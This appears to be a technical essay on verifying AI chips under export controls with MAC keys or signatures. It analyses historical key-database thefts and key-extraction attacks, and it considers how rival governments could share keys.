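GSMA is checking which of its specifications use quantum-vulnerable cryptography and planned to publish the list by the end of 2026. At a meeting in Shanghai in June, three companies demonstrated a quantum-resistant way to deliver eSIM keys in a factory, according to GSMA's *Quantum-Safe or Quantum-Vulnerable?* (2026). GSMA and its members are also testing quantum-resistant algorithms on SIM cards, which have little memory and processing power.

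Nobody in these projects seems to want shared keys everywhere. Mattsson and colleagues say that telecom engineers once considered adding pre-shared keys to IPsec, which protects links between pieces of network equipment, but that new public-key algorithms have made this unnecessary. They object that each pair of communicating machines would need its own key, in addition to the certificates the network still requires. They add that the Pentagon will not test or use commercial products of this kind, a stricter position than the National Security Agency's cautious advice on pre-shared keys.

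Their first objection, about the number of keys, applies less to AI chips. If 1,000 machines all had to communicate with one another, they would need 499,500 keys. A million chips that report to one verifier need only a million, because the chips don't have to authenticate one another. SIM cards are likewise each tied to one home operator, which is a large part of why shared keys work for them. The second objection still applies, because a GPU that authenticates with a MAC would need signatures to check its firmware. Mattsson and colleagues consider the new algorithms particularly urgent for devices with built-in verification keys that nobody can update.

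## Thefts from central key databases

A verifier that checks AI chips with MACs needs a key database like a mobile operator's, unless another party prepares its challenges and answers. Thieves have targeted such databases in three well-known cases.

### Why reading the database is enough

A thief who copies a list of public keys gains nothing, because the maker may publish the list anyway. To do harm, the thief has to change the list, for example by putting their own public key next to a genuine chip's serial number. The verifier can detect this by keeping copies in several places and comparing their hashes.

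A thief who copies a million MAC keys can answer challenges while posing as any of the chips. Copying leaves the database unchanged and the chips still answer correctly, so neither comparing copies of the database nor challenging the chips reveals the theft.

Recovery is also harder with secret keys than with public keys. The verifier can restore a damaged list of public keys from a clean copy, but after a theft of secret keys, every device needs a new key, which usually means replacing the hardware or bringing it in to be rekeyed.

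### SecurID tokens and Lockheed Martin

RSA, an American security company, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every minute. Each token computes the code from the time and a secret "seed". The customer's login server has the same seed and computes the same code. RSA generated the seeds for its hardware tokens and kept copies after delivery.

On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. It did not say whether the stolen information included seeds. A year later General Keith Alexander, then head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), blamed China for the theft in testimony to a Senate committee.

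In May 2011 the defence contractor Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network. RSA confirmed in June that the attackers had used information from the March theft. Lockheed said it had stopped them before they took any customer, programme or employee data. RSA then offered to replace many customers' tokens, of which roughly 40 million were in use in total, and its parent company, EMC, took a charge of $66.3 million for the quarter. RSA never published a full investigation report, but replacing tokens makes little sense if the seeds were still secret.

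A thief who stole SecurID keys still had to work out which token belonged to whom, and normally also needed the user's PIN. A GPU has no PIN, and its serial number is not secret.

### SIM keys at Gemalto

Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards, put a secret key into each card and sent a copy to the mobile operator. On 19 February 2015 the news site The Intercept published documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden. The documents described a joint operation by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, to steal these keys, which would let the agencies decrypt phone calls. According to Softpedia's *Gemalto Finds No Evidence of NSA GCHQ Stealing SIM Keys*, GCHQ claimed in a 2010 slide that it had planted malware on several Gemalto machines and believed it had access to the company's whole network.

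Gemalto (2015) replied six days later that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It said it had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010 and could not identify the intruders. But it said they had reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale.

Gemalto argued that the agencies had instead tried to intercept keys on their way from suppliers to operators. By its reading of the leaked documents, only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one table came from SIM suppliers. The documents reported that 300,000 keys were stolen from a Somali operator, but Gemalto said it had never sold cards to that operator. Interception had failed against Pakistani networks, where Gemalto was using a secure transfer system.

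Some of this is persuasive, especially the failure in Pakistan, which the agencies' own documents record. Gemalto's assurance about its inner networks is weaker, because it is based on the company detecting nothing there, and copying a file may leave no trace. Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* summarises a later report by The Intercept, in which several security researchers accused the company of badly playing down the attack.

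Gemalto also said stolen keys would have exposed only 2G calls, because a spy with a 3G or 4G key could not connect to the network. This is hard to reconcile with how SIM authentication works, because an eavesdropper who has the secret key and knows the operator's functions can compute the encryption key from the network's challenge without connecting to the network. The claim holds only if the operator uses functions or constants that the thief doesn't have.

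Gemalto announced no recall and gave no figure for the cost. It pointed out that most 2G cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months, so many of the stolen keys would have expired on their own.

### SK Telecom

SK Telecom is South Korea's largest mobile operator. Its case is the best documented of the three because the privacy regulator and a public-private team under the science ministry each investigated it.

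The intruders installed their first malware on 6 August 2021, on a server that held unencrypted passwords for other machines. According to The Asia Business Daily, they reached the subscriber server, which stores the SIM keys, that December. On 18 April 2025 they took 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data covering every subscriber.

According to the Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025), the regulator found that the theft affected 23,244,649 users and that SK Telecom had stored 26,144,363 SIM keys without encryption. It also found that SK Telecom knew its rivals encrypted their keys, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014. The ministry's team counted about 26.96 million stolen subscriber identities, which included those of watches and other connected devices, according to Kan's *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025).

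SK Telecom missed a chance to stop the intruders three years earlier. When a server restarted abnormally in February 2022, the company investigated but checked only one of six logs. Checking the other five would have revealed the malware on the subscriber server, the ministry's Ryu Je-myung said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025).

The attacker's identity remains uncertain. The main malware was BPFDoor, which security firms cited by The Korea Times (2025) associate with a China-based group called Red Menshen. This is a reason to suspect the group, but other attackers can use the same tool. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had cloned a SIM card with the stolen keys. They could not rule out earlier leaks of some other data, because the company had no logs for a period of two and a half years.

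SK Telecom offered its customers new SIM cards. A month after the theft, it had replaced 2.1 million, fewer than one in ten, The Asia Business Daily reported. The company said that by 19 June it had replaced the cards of about 9 million customers who had reserved a new one. It said it also offered a "SIM Reset", which uses software to change authentication information on the card. For everyone else, it relied on network systems that detect and block cloned cards.

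The costs went far beyond the cards:

- The regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $91 million), a record. SK Telecom sued in January 2026 to overturn the fine, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom files lawsuit to revoke record $91 mil. fine* (2026).
- It promised customers discounts and extra data worth 500 billion won in SK Telecom's *SKT, 고객 신뢰 회복 위한 ‘책임과 약속’ 프로그램 발표* (2025), a press release about regaining their trust.
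- It waived exit fees for customers who left before mid-July. The chief executive had warned that this could cost more than 7 trillion won over three years, as Daum News' *SK Telecom ordered to waive cancellation fees after data breach* reports. This was a forecast by a company that did not want to waive the fees.
- It rejected a consumer agency's proposal to pay each customer 100,000 won. Nam (2026), in *SK Telecom rejects arbitration recommending W100,000 compensation per customer*, puts the potential total at 2.3 trillion won.

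SK Telecom reported that its operating income fell 41.1% in 2025, to 1.07 trillion won. In AllMind's transcript of the earnings call, *SKM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company attributed the fall partly to the incident, including the replacement of SIM cards. It has since finished encrypting its SIM keys and plans to spend about 700 billion won on security over five years, according to its security white paper, *SKT 정보보호백서 2025* (2025).

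### How the three cases compare

| | SecurID | Gemalto | SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stored | Token seeds | SIM keys for many operators | SIM keys of its own subscribers |
| Who took it | China, according to the head of the NSA | The NSA and GCHQ, according to leaked documents | Unknown |
| What was lost | Probably seeds | Disputed | 26.1 million keys |
| How the thief used it | In an attack on Lockheed Martin | To decrypt calls, if the documents are right | No known use |
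| Time to detection | Weeks | Noticed intrusions in 2010, identified the likely culprits in 2015 | More than three years after entry |
| Recovery | New tokens, $66.3 million charge | No recall announced | 9 million new SIM cards within about two months, plus the fine and compensation |

States are suspected in the first two cases, and in both they apparently attacked a supplier to get at its customers. An exporting government should expect similar attacks, since states that want restricted chips have a motive to steal the keys that identify those chips.

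Only RSA discovered its theft quickly. SK Telecom noticed in the month the data left, but by then the intruders had been in its subscriber server for 40 months. They also took a conspicuous amount of data. A database with one 32-byte key for each of a million chips would be about 300 times smaller than the data taken from SK Telecom, and intruders could copy it out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in less than three seconds.

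Re-keying was possible because tokens and SIM cards are cheap and their users wanted replacements. Even so, more than half of SK Telecom's customers still had not received a new card by the time the company had worked through its reservations for replacements.

### A million chips whose keys nobody can change

Suppose someone steals the database of keys for a million AI chips abroad, and the maker fixed those keys in the silicon. A smuggler who wants to move 5,000 of the chips from Malaysia to China needs only their 5,000 keys, which take up 160 kilobytes. A laptop in Malaysia can then answer the location checks with correct MACs and normal response times. If the stolen database includes the keys for usage licences, the smuggler can also forge licences that keep the chips running.

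A phone network can detect a cloned SIM because the clone and the original may both try to connect. Here the genuine chips in China do not respond, so the verifier receives one answer per chip, as expected. The verifier would learn of the theft only from another source, such as an informer or an inspection.

Random inspections could work quite well. If 5,000 of a million chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 0.5% chance of being one of them. If inspectors choose 600 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. A chip that passes its hourly checks but isn't in its rack would show that somebody has its key, though not whether they took it from the database or from the chip.

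The verifier would then have to restore trust in the other 995,000. It could not send new keys encrypted with the old ones, because the thief could decrypt them. Public-key encryption alone would not help either. The owner's server sits between the verifier and the chip, so an owner with the stolen key could pose as the chip and receive the new key.

Physically re-keying the chips would be possible only if they had a rewritable key store. If an inspector took ten minutes per chip, re-keying a million chips would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. The owners would also have to let inspectors in. Replacing the chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each would cost $30 billion.

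Spare keys, which the maker puts in each chip before sale, are the most practical remedy. If the maker keeps the databases of spare keys offline, the verifier can request a MAC under the spare key after a theft, and a command under that key can make the chip stop accepting licences under the stolen one. This limits the damage only after the theft is discovered, which may take months or years.

### Keeping the keys out of reach

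Encrypting the database, as SK Telecom's rivals did, protects against someone who steals a disk or a backup. It protects much less against an intruder who controls the server, because the server has to decrypt the keys to use them. LG Uplus' press release *LG유플러스-ICTK, 고객이 안심하는 양자보안 만든다* (2025) describes a plan to regenerate keys from a PUF in the operator's key-management server instead of storing them. This also protects against theft of stored data, but an intruder might still be able to request the regenerated keys from the running server.

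A hardware security module gives more protection, because an intruder cannot copy the keys out of it. If the module can only check tags, an intruder cannot use it to make a laptop pass as a chip. If the module issues licences, an intruder could request them for smuggled chips, but only while inside the system, and a counter in the module would show that it had issued more licences than the authority ordered. This looks like the best protection for a database that has to stay online. However, the keys are still exposed on their way from the factory to the module, which is where the agencies seem to have attacked the SIM suppliers' customers.

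The maker could also delete its copies after delivery. If RSA had done this, the intruders would have had to attack its customers one at a time. The verifier's database would still be a target, though, and nobody could prove that no other copies existed. The maker also could no longer replace a database the verifier lost or supply authentication vectors to another verifier later.

Separate databases for each batch of chips limit how much one theft can expose, but only if they have different administrators and passwords. SK Telecom kept its data on three servers, and the intruders stole it from all three.

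How useful a stolen database is to a smuggler also depends on how the maker assigns chips to batches. With 100 databases of 10,000 chips each, a smuggler whose 5,000 chips all came from one batch needs to steal only one database. If the maker shuffles the chips before sale, one stolen database covers only about 50 of the smuggler's chips. But having more databases makes it more likely that at least one is stolen. If each has an independent 1% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft is 63%. The expected loss is still 10,000 keys a year, the same as for a single database of all 1 million keys with a 1% chance of theft, so splitting the database mainly makes the worst case less likely.

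Single-use lists can remove the need for a key database in location checks. Before selling a chip, the maker could compute a challenge, a token and a hashed answer for every hourly check over ten years, and then delete the key. The 87,600 entries take up 4.2 megabytes per chip, or 4.2 terabytes for the fleet, if each is 48 bytes as in the earlier design based on SIM cards.

The list, like a month's supply of authentication vectors, must stay secret from the chip's owner, who could otherwise collect the genuine chip's answers in advance. At a thousand answers per second, collecting ten years' worth would take a minute and a half. But the owner could do this only for chips in their possession, so one theft would not let a stranger impersonate the whole fleet. The lists would not work for usage reports.

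### If the thief takes the signing key instead

Defenders of shared keys can reply that signatures also depend on a central secret. A thief who stole the manufacturer's signing keys could forge signatures as well as an attacker with a quantum computer could. The theft would be catastrophic, and copying a signing key, like copying a key database, leaves no trace in the chips.

But the manufacturer needs the root key only to certify new chips or intermediate keys. It can therefore keep that key in a module with no network connection, whereas the MAC keys have to be available whenever a chip reports. Stealing the root key also gives a thief different powers than stealing the MAC keys does.

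| | Stolen MAC key database | Stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks and usage reports | The thief can answer for every existing chip | With the root key, the thief can certify invented chips |
| Usage licences | The thief can write licences for every chip | With the licence key, the same |
| Firmware | No direct effect | With the firmware key, the thief can sign altered versions |
| Restoring the chips' identities | Every chip needs a new secret | Verifiers need a new root public key |
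| Restoring licences or firmware checks | Every chip needs a new licence secret | Every chip needs a new public key |

A thief who steals the manufacturer's root key does not learn the private keys inside existing chips. If the verifier recorded each chip's public key at the factory, it can reject certificates for any other key. The manufacturer can then create a new root key and certify the million recorded public keys again, which takes about 17 minutes at a thousand signatures per second and requires no physical access to the chips. This recovery does not work after the theft of a MAC database, because the thief then has the same secrets as the chips.

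For licences, the advantage of signatures mostly disappears, because the authority cannot replace a public key fixed in a million chips after a thief steals the matching private key. It can give each chip a spare public key in advance, but it can also give a spare secret to a chip that uses MACs.

If the chips use MACs but still check their firmware with signatures, the manufacturer has to protect both the firmware signing key and the key database, because a thief who steals either one can make a chip's reports worthless.

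## What one extracted key gives an attacker

A governed chip contains a copy of its own key, so a smuggler who has the chip can try to extract the key without breaking into the verifier's database. How the maker assigned the keys determines whether extracting one key breaks the whole scheme.

### Three ways to assign keys

The maker could put the same random key in every chip. This is the easiest option to manufacture, and the verifier needs to store only 32 bytes.

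It could instead compute each chip's key from a master key *K*:

*k*ᵢ = HMAC(*K*, serial number *i*).

Each chip stores only its own *k*ᵢ, while the verifier keeps *K* and computes a chip's key from it when needed. HMAC is one-way, so an attacker who extracts *k*ᵢ cannot feasibly compute *K* or any other chip's key.

Finally, the maker could generate an independent random key for each chip and give the verifier the full list. As with derived keys, an owner who opens a chip gets only that chip's key. To get every chip's key from the verifier, a thief would have to steal the whole list, rather than just the master key used to derive keys in the other scheme.

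| Arrangement | One extraction, attestation | One extraction, licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Same key in all chips | Attacker can answer for every chip | Attacker can write licences for every chip |
| Derived keys, master key kept by the verifier | Attacker can answer for that chip | Attacker can write licences for that chip |
| Derived keys, extraction from a field device that holds the master key | Attacker can answer for every chip | Attacker can write licences for every chip |
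| Independent random keys | Attacker can answer for that chip | Attacker can write licences for that chip |
| Signatures, with a separate key pair for each chip's attestation | Attacker can answer for that chip | Nothing |

If all chips share one key, any owner who extracts it could also send false usage reports in a competitor's name. Adding a serial number to each report would not prevent this, because the forger can write any serial number and compute a correct MAC over it.

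If a chip uses the same secret key for attestation and licensing, a single extraction lets the owner cheat in both. SIM cards have this problem. According to *A Practical Guide to Differential Power Analysis of USIM Cards* (2018), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, an attacker who extracts a card's secrets can pose as the subscriber to the network, pose as the network to the subscriber, and decrypt the subscriber's traffic.

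### When device keys reveal the master key

Derived keys are safe only if the derivation is one-way. Suppose a chip maker computed each key as *k* = *a* · *s* + *b* (mod 101), where *s* is the serial number and *a* and *b* are the master secret. Chips 3 and 5 have the keys 41 and 55. An attacker who extracts both sees that the key rises by 14 when the serial number rises by 2, so *a* is 7 and *b* is 20. The attacker can then calculate that chip 9's key is 83 without access to that chip.

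HDCP, a system that protects high-definition video on the cable between a player and a screen, had a larger version of this weakness. Its designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates and wrote their own algorithm to fit. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) proved that the master secret amounted to a table of 40 by 40 numbers and that each device's private key was a linear function of it. With the keys of 40 suitable devices, an attacker could compute the whole table in seconds on a desktop computer. About 30% of random sets of 40 devices are suitable, and 99.9% of random sets of 50 contain a suitable 40. The attacker might not have to open any devices, because the licensing authority sold manufacturers 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

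In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online. Intel confirmed that it was genuine and could authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. In *The master key* (2024), a talk at the hacker conference 38C3, the speakers say they posted it and had derived it from public sources and fairly cheap hardware. CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that anyone with the master key could compute valid keys for unlicensed devices and decrypt video between licensed ones. Intel said it would rely on legal remedies against anyone who sold unlicensed devices, TechSpot reported. The next version of HDCP used standard encryption instead.

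A maker of AI chips can avoid this mistake by using HMAC or another well-tested function. Crosby and colleagues recommended the same in 2001.

### When the master key is in the field

A one-way derivation does not help if an attacker can reach a device that holds the master key. In KeeLoq, a remote-control system for opening car and garage doors, each remote has its own key, but each receiver contains the manufacturer's key, which it uses to compute the key of a new remote.

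In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World*, Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues extracted both individual remotes' keys and the manufacturer's key from commercial KeeLoq products by measuring their power consumption. A remote's key let them clone only that remote. With the manufacturer's key, an attacker could copy any remote that relied on it after intercepting two of its messages from up to 100 metres away, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Remote keyless entry system for cars and buildings is hacked* (2008). KeeLoq had been in use since the mid-1990s, and the university named Toyota among the carmakers that relied on it.

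A more recent example is Secret, a blockchain network that hides the contents of its transactions. All the computers that validate transactions share one master key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted one validator's private key from its protected memory and used it to get the master key.

Putting the master key in landmark servers or inspectors' portable readers would let them check any chip without contacting headquarters, but it would also give attackers more places to steal the key. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research that fewer than 500 landmark servers could locate chips accurately around the world. If 500 servers each held the master key, and each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of losing it to an attacker, the chance that at least one would lose it within a year would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

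The verifier could avoid this by giving each server its own keys. For server *j* and chip *i*, headquarters computes

*k*ᵢⱼ = HMAC(*k*ᵢ, *j*)

and sends the result to the server. The chip computes the same value from its own key when that server challenges it. A server responsible for 20,000 chips then holds 640 kilobytes of keys. Somebody who steals them can impersonate those chips to that server, but not to any other, and cannot compute the chips' original keys or write licences with them.

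### The cost of freeing 10,000 chips

Let *C* be the cost of extracting one key. A smuggler who wants to free 10,000 chips from the scheme pays *C* if they all share a key and 10,000 *C* if each has its own. This makes separate keys look 10,000 times better, but the first extraction usually costs far more than the later ones, because the attacker has to develop a method and buy equipment. If *F* is this initial cost and *c* is the cost of each extraction afterwards, the totals are

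shared key: *F* + *c*,
separate keys: *F* + 10,000 *c*.

The table assumes an initial cost of $10 million and leaves out the price of the chips.

| Cost of each extraction (*c*) | Shared key | Separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 million | $11 million |
| $10,000 | $10 million | $110 million |
| $100,000 | $10.1 million | $1.01 billion |

If extraction becomes cheap after the first success, separate keys add only 10% to the smuggler's costs. If chips cost $30,000 each, the billion-dollar project that Petrie's licence circuits are meant to stop could buy 10,000 of them and have $700 million left, or $70,000 per chip. Even if the extraction method cost nothing to develop, separate keys would stop the project only if each extraction cost more than about $70,000.

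Extraction may also ruin some chips. This hardly matters if the chips share a key, because the smuggler can sacrifice a few to free all the others. If each chip has its own key, the key from a ruined chip is useless. If each attempt costs $1,000 and destroys a $30,000 chip one time in five, freeing 10,000 chips takes 12,500 attempts. Those attempts cost $12.5 million plus $75 million in lost chips, or $8,750 per surviving chip. A designer can therefore protect separate keys by making extraction destructive, even if each attempt is inexpensive.

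### How quickly extraction became cheap

In the published cases, later extractions took little effort. Breaking KeeLoq took about two years of research, much of it spent finding out why the first measurements failed. An early summary of the results, quoted in *KeeLoq Still Broken*, said that extracting a remote's key took less than an hour and extracting the manufacturer's key took less than a day. In *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis*, Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2009) reported that extracting the manufacturer's key had at first required about 10,000 measurements and now required one. They added that most of their findings apply in principle to any symmetric cipher whose circuits or software lack protection against such measurements, so a strong algorithm such as AES would not be enough by itself.

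An attacker who extracts a SIM card's key can clone the card. In *Small Tweaks Do Not Help*, Liu, Yu and colleagues studied 3G and 4G cards whose authentication functions use AES. They recovered the keys of eight cards from various operators and manufacturers in 10 to 40 minutes each, according to the abstract of a talk about the work, *Cloning 3G/4G SIM Cards with a PC and an Oscilloscope*. In a demonstration, a cloned card reset the password of a payment app, according to the talk's slides (Black Hat, 2015). The cards also contained nearly a dozen other secret values that obscured the algorithm, but these did not prevent the attack.

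Each extraction yielded only one subscriber's key. At 40 minutes each, extracting 10,000 keys would take about 6,700 hours, or four weeks on ten workbenches running day and night. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $670,000. If extracting keys from GPUs were as easy, it would add about 0.2% to the cost of $300 million worth of chips.

A GPU should be harder to attack than a SIM card. According to the Black Hat slides, the problem is that makers of cheap devices have small budgets for security evaluations, and the maker of a $30,000 chip can afford to spend much more. Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the company's secret key is on the same silicon as the GPU's circuits, which makes it hard to remove. According to the article, removing it would take highly specialised tools, but that might not deter a motivated attacker.

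Estimates of an attack's cost can also be badly wrong. Earlier researchers estimated that the equipment for spying on a server processor's memory traffic would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it on newer memory for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. A governance scheme that relied on the first figure would have overestimated the cost of the equipment by a factor of about 170.

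### Signatures have the same problem in attestation

The Hacker News (October 2025) reported that Chuang and colleagues had attacked trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor meant to keep programs and data secret even from whoever runs the machine. The targets included Intel server processors, which prove their identity with signatures. The researchers extracted a signing key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted, and could then sign false reports on any processor.

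They also ran AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. They did not need the GPU's key, because they could present an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. The attack also does not show how much it would cost to extract a key from a GPU, because it reads data travelling between a processor and its separate memory modules, and a key that never leaves the GPU's silicon would not appear there.

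Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to resist, and SC Media reported that neither plans to issue mitigations.

A signing key in a chip is no safer from extraction than a MAC key stored there. Signatures also do not guarantee that one extraction affects only one machine. Many customers of trusted execution environments only want to know that they are dealing with some genuine processor. A forger with one extracted key can deceive any number of them, as if all the processors shared a key. Under export controls, the verifier asks about a particular chip on its register, so the forger needs that chip's key, whether the scheme uses signatures or MACs.

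Signing usage licences removes the danger of key extraction, because the chip holds only the authority's public key. If licences use MACs instead, giving each chip its own key limits each extraction to one chip, but an owner who extracts the key can still issue licences for that chip.

### Finding and blocking stolen keys

One sign that a key has been extracted is its use in two places at once. Suppose landmark servers in Singapore and Tokyo, about 5,300 kilometres apart, challenge the same serial number at the same moment, and both receive a correct answer within 5 milliseconds. A signal can travel at most 750 kilometres and back in that time, so at least two devices must have the key.

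This catches only smugglers who use one key for several machines. A smuggler can avoid detection by extracting a key from each chip and preventing the genuine chips from sending messages, as in the earlier example of the stolen database.

A verifier that discovers a stolen key can blocklist a single serial number if the maker gave each chip its own key. If the chips share a key, rejecting the stolen key also means rejecting every legitimate chip that uses it.

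Blocklists also fail against an attacker who has a master key. HDCP devices had to reject keys on a list of known leaks, but Crosby and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with the master key could create new keys not on the list. They also described a device that would repeat the other device's identity back to it, which no blocklist could stop. A register of all the chips the maker has sold would catch invented identities, but not copies of real ones. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain networks have responded to TEE.fail similarly, by accepting only listed processors in physically secure places or by checking processors' locations.

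A blocked key is useless in attestation because the verifier decides whether to accept an answer. In licensing, the chip decides whether to accept a licence, so an owner who has extracted a MAC key can forge licences even after the authority stops issuing them. A command authenticated with a spare key could make the chip reject the forged licences, but the owner could choose not to deliver it.

Some attestation schemes hide which chip answered, for example so that cloud companies need not reveal how they move their machines around. In an anonymous group signature, each chip has its own private key, but verifiers check all the signatures with one group public key. A valid signature shows that a chip in the group made it, but not which one.

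Anonymous signatures make a stolen key harder to detect, because 10,000 answers signed with it look like answers from 10,000 different chips. They also make the key harder to block, because the verifier has no serial number to put on a list. If the stolen private key becomes public, the verifier can test whether a particular signature was made with it. If the thief keeps it secret, the scheme needs either an authority that can lift the anonymity or a way for each chip to prove that it did not make an earlier suspicious signature.

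As a compromise, each chip can use a fixed pseudonym with each verifier. The verifier can then recognise repeated answers from one key and block that pseudonym without learning the serial number. But an exporting government needs to know which of the chips it approved are still in place, so chips could not remain anonymous in its location checks.

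## Dividing the keys among rival governments

Giving each chip its own key limits what an owner gains from extracting one, but the verifier still holds every chip's key. If the verifier is the United States, China has little reason to believe its findings, and vice versa. To use symmetric keys together, rival states could divide each chip's key so that no state can use it alone (split custody), or each state could put its own key into every chip.

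### One key in three shares

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir instead hides the secret in a curve and gives each person one point on it. For a key that any two of three states can use, the curve is a straight line.

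Suppose the key is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The slope of the line is a random number, say 65, so state number *i* receives the share 42 + 65*i*. The United States (state 1) gets 10, China (state 2) gets 75 and Switzerland (state 3) gets 43.

Two points determine a line, so any two states can compute the key together. The United States and China compute 2 × 10 − 75 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97. China and Switzerland compute 3 × 75 − 2 × 43 = 139, which is also 42. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is exactly one slope that gives the United States the share 10. A thief who steals one state's database therefore learns none of the keys, however much computing power the thief has. However, the chip contains the complete key, so dividing the verifiers' copy does not stop an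 owner from extracting the key from the chip.

### Checking a tag without assembling the key

Once two states have combined their shares of the key to check a tag, both know it and either can forge tags. They need a way to use the key without either seeing it.

Rival governments could each hold a share of a key and combine the shares in a common device. In Shamir's example, each of a company's executives carries a card with one share of the company's signing key. A device rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs a cheque and then destroys the key. Shamir saw no need to protect the device against inspection, because it holds no secret between uses. Rival governments would still worry that a hidden circuit could copy every key the device rebuilds.

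The other option is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their secret inputs without revealing them to one another. This is easy with Wegman and Carter's MAC, *t* = *a* · *m* + *b*, because it only requires multiplying one secret by a public number and adding another secret. Suppose *a* is 42, shared as above, and *b* is 5, shared using a line with slope 30. For the message *m* = 3, the chip computes 42 × 3 + 5 = 131, or 34 modulo 97. Each state applies the same formula to its own shares of *a* and *b*.

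| State | Share of *a* | Share of *b* | Result for *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| China | 75 | 65 | 96 |
| Switzerland | 43 | 95 | 30 |

The United States and China combine their results as they would combine shares and get 2 × 65 − 96 = 34, the correct tag. Neither has learned *a* or *b*. But this MAC needs a new *b* for every message, and each share is as long as the secret, so every state would still have to store 1.4 terabytes for a million chips.

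MACs built from AES or a hash function avoid that storage but are harder to compute jointly. AES repeatedly replaces bytes in a way that does not preserve addition, so the governments have to exchange messages at every stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit methods for joint computation, with a subcategory for MACs, and describes symmetric algorithms as "threshold-unfriendly". The work is at an early stage. NIST scheduled 24 talks for September and October 2026 to preview submissions.

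*Symphony* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned submission for three parties, one of which may cheat. It reports about 42,000 AES encryptions a second, although the code for MACs was still unfinished in January. A million chips that report hourly produce 278 reports a second. If each chip hashes its report and computes the MAC of the 32-byte hash, the states can hash the report openly too and need to compute only the MAC jointly. That takes about three AES encryptions per report, or 830 a second for the fleet, which is well below the reported rate. Petrie's symmetric licence blocks would need about 230,000 encryptions a second, which is too many.

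A location check could tolerate the delay of sending messages between distant capitals, because the landmark server records when the chip's answer arrives and the states can check the tag later. In the simplest version of the protocol, one encryption takes 30 rounds of messages, and at least two of the three encryptions in a check have to run one after the other. If each round took 100 milliseconds, a check would take at least six seconds.

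The calculation should reveal only whether the tag is valid, as a hardware module that only checks tags does. If it revealed the correct tag, a dishonest state could use the calculation to forge reports. Morita and colleagues' design can leave the correct tag divided into shares, so the states could also jointly compare it with the tag on the report.

### The same states that can check can forge

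Joint computation stops any single state from forging a tag, but any group that can check a tag can also forge one. In the example, the United States and Switzerland could pool their shares, forge a report and present it to China. China could therefore rely on a valid tag only if it trusted that the other two had not colluded. If using the key requires all three shares, China can be sure that nobody forged the report without its help, but any state can then block every check by withholding its share.

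| Shares needed | States needed to check or forge | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Shamir thought schemes for dividing a key were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", since the group can choose how large a majority may act and how large a minority may block. The available protocols do not always offer that choice. Morita and colleagues split the key into three parts and give each of three parties a different two. Any two parties together have the whole key and can forge. But if one party stops responding, the others abort the calculation, so a single state can block it.

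*MiniMPC* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned protocol that stays secure even if all parties but one are dishonest, which would suit a key that needs all three shares. A single party can still halt the calculation, however, and the team had no speeds to report in January. The protocol also needs a few initial "oblivious transfers", in which one party sends two messages and the other receives only one, without the sender learning which. The parties can choose a quantum-vulnerable or quantum-resistant method for this step, but both examples in the paper rely on public-key assumptions, which a symmetric scheme was supposed to avoid.

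Other parts of a protocol can also weaken its quantum resistance. Morita and colleagues consider their protocol plausibly quantum-resistant except for the encrypted connections between the parties, which three states could set up with pre-shared keys instead. Parties use "commitments" to prove that they have not changed their shares, but Brandão and Peralta warn against publishing elliptic-curve commitments, because a quantum computer could recover an AES-256 key from them.

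### A separate key for each state

Alternatively, each chip can hold three keys, one each for the United States, China and Switzerland, and return its report with three tags, one from each key. Each state checks its own tag, so this requires no joint computation. Three 32-byte tags take up 96 bytes, the same as an elliptic-curve signature on the 384-bit curve P-384. ML-DSA-44, a quantum-resistant signature, takes 2,420 bytes (Regenscheid, 2026), enough room for 75 such tags.

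A state can forge only the tag that it checks itself, so it cannot fool anyone else. This may be most of what three states in a treaty need. If a chip in China reports a banned training run, the United States and Switzerland can each confirm from their own tags, without relying on the other's word, that the report came from the chip or from someone who extracted its keys.

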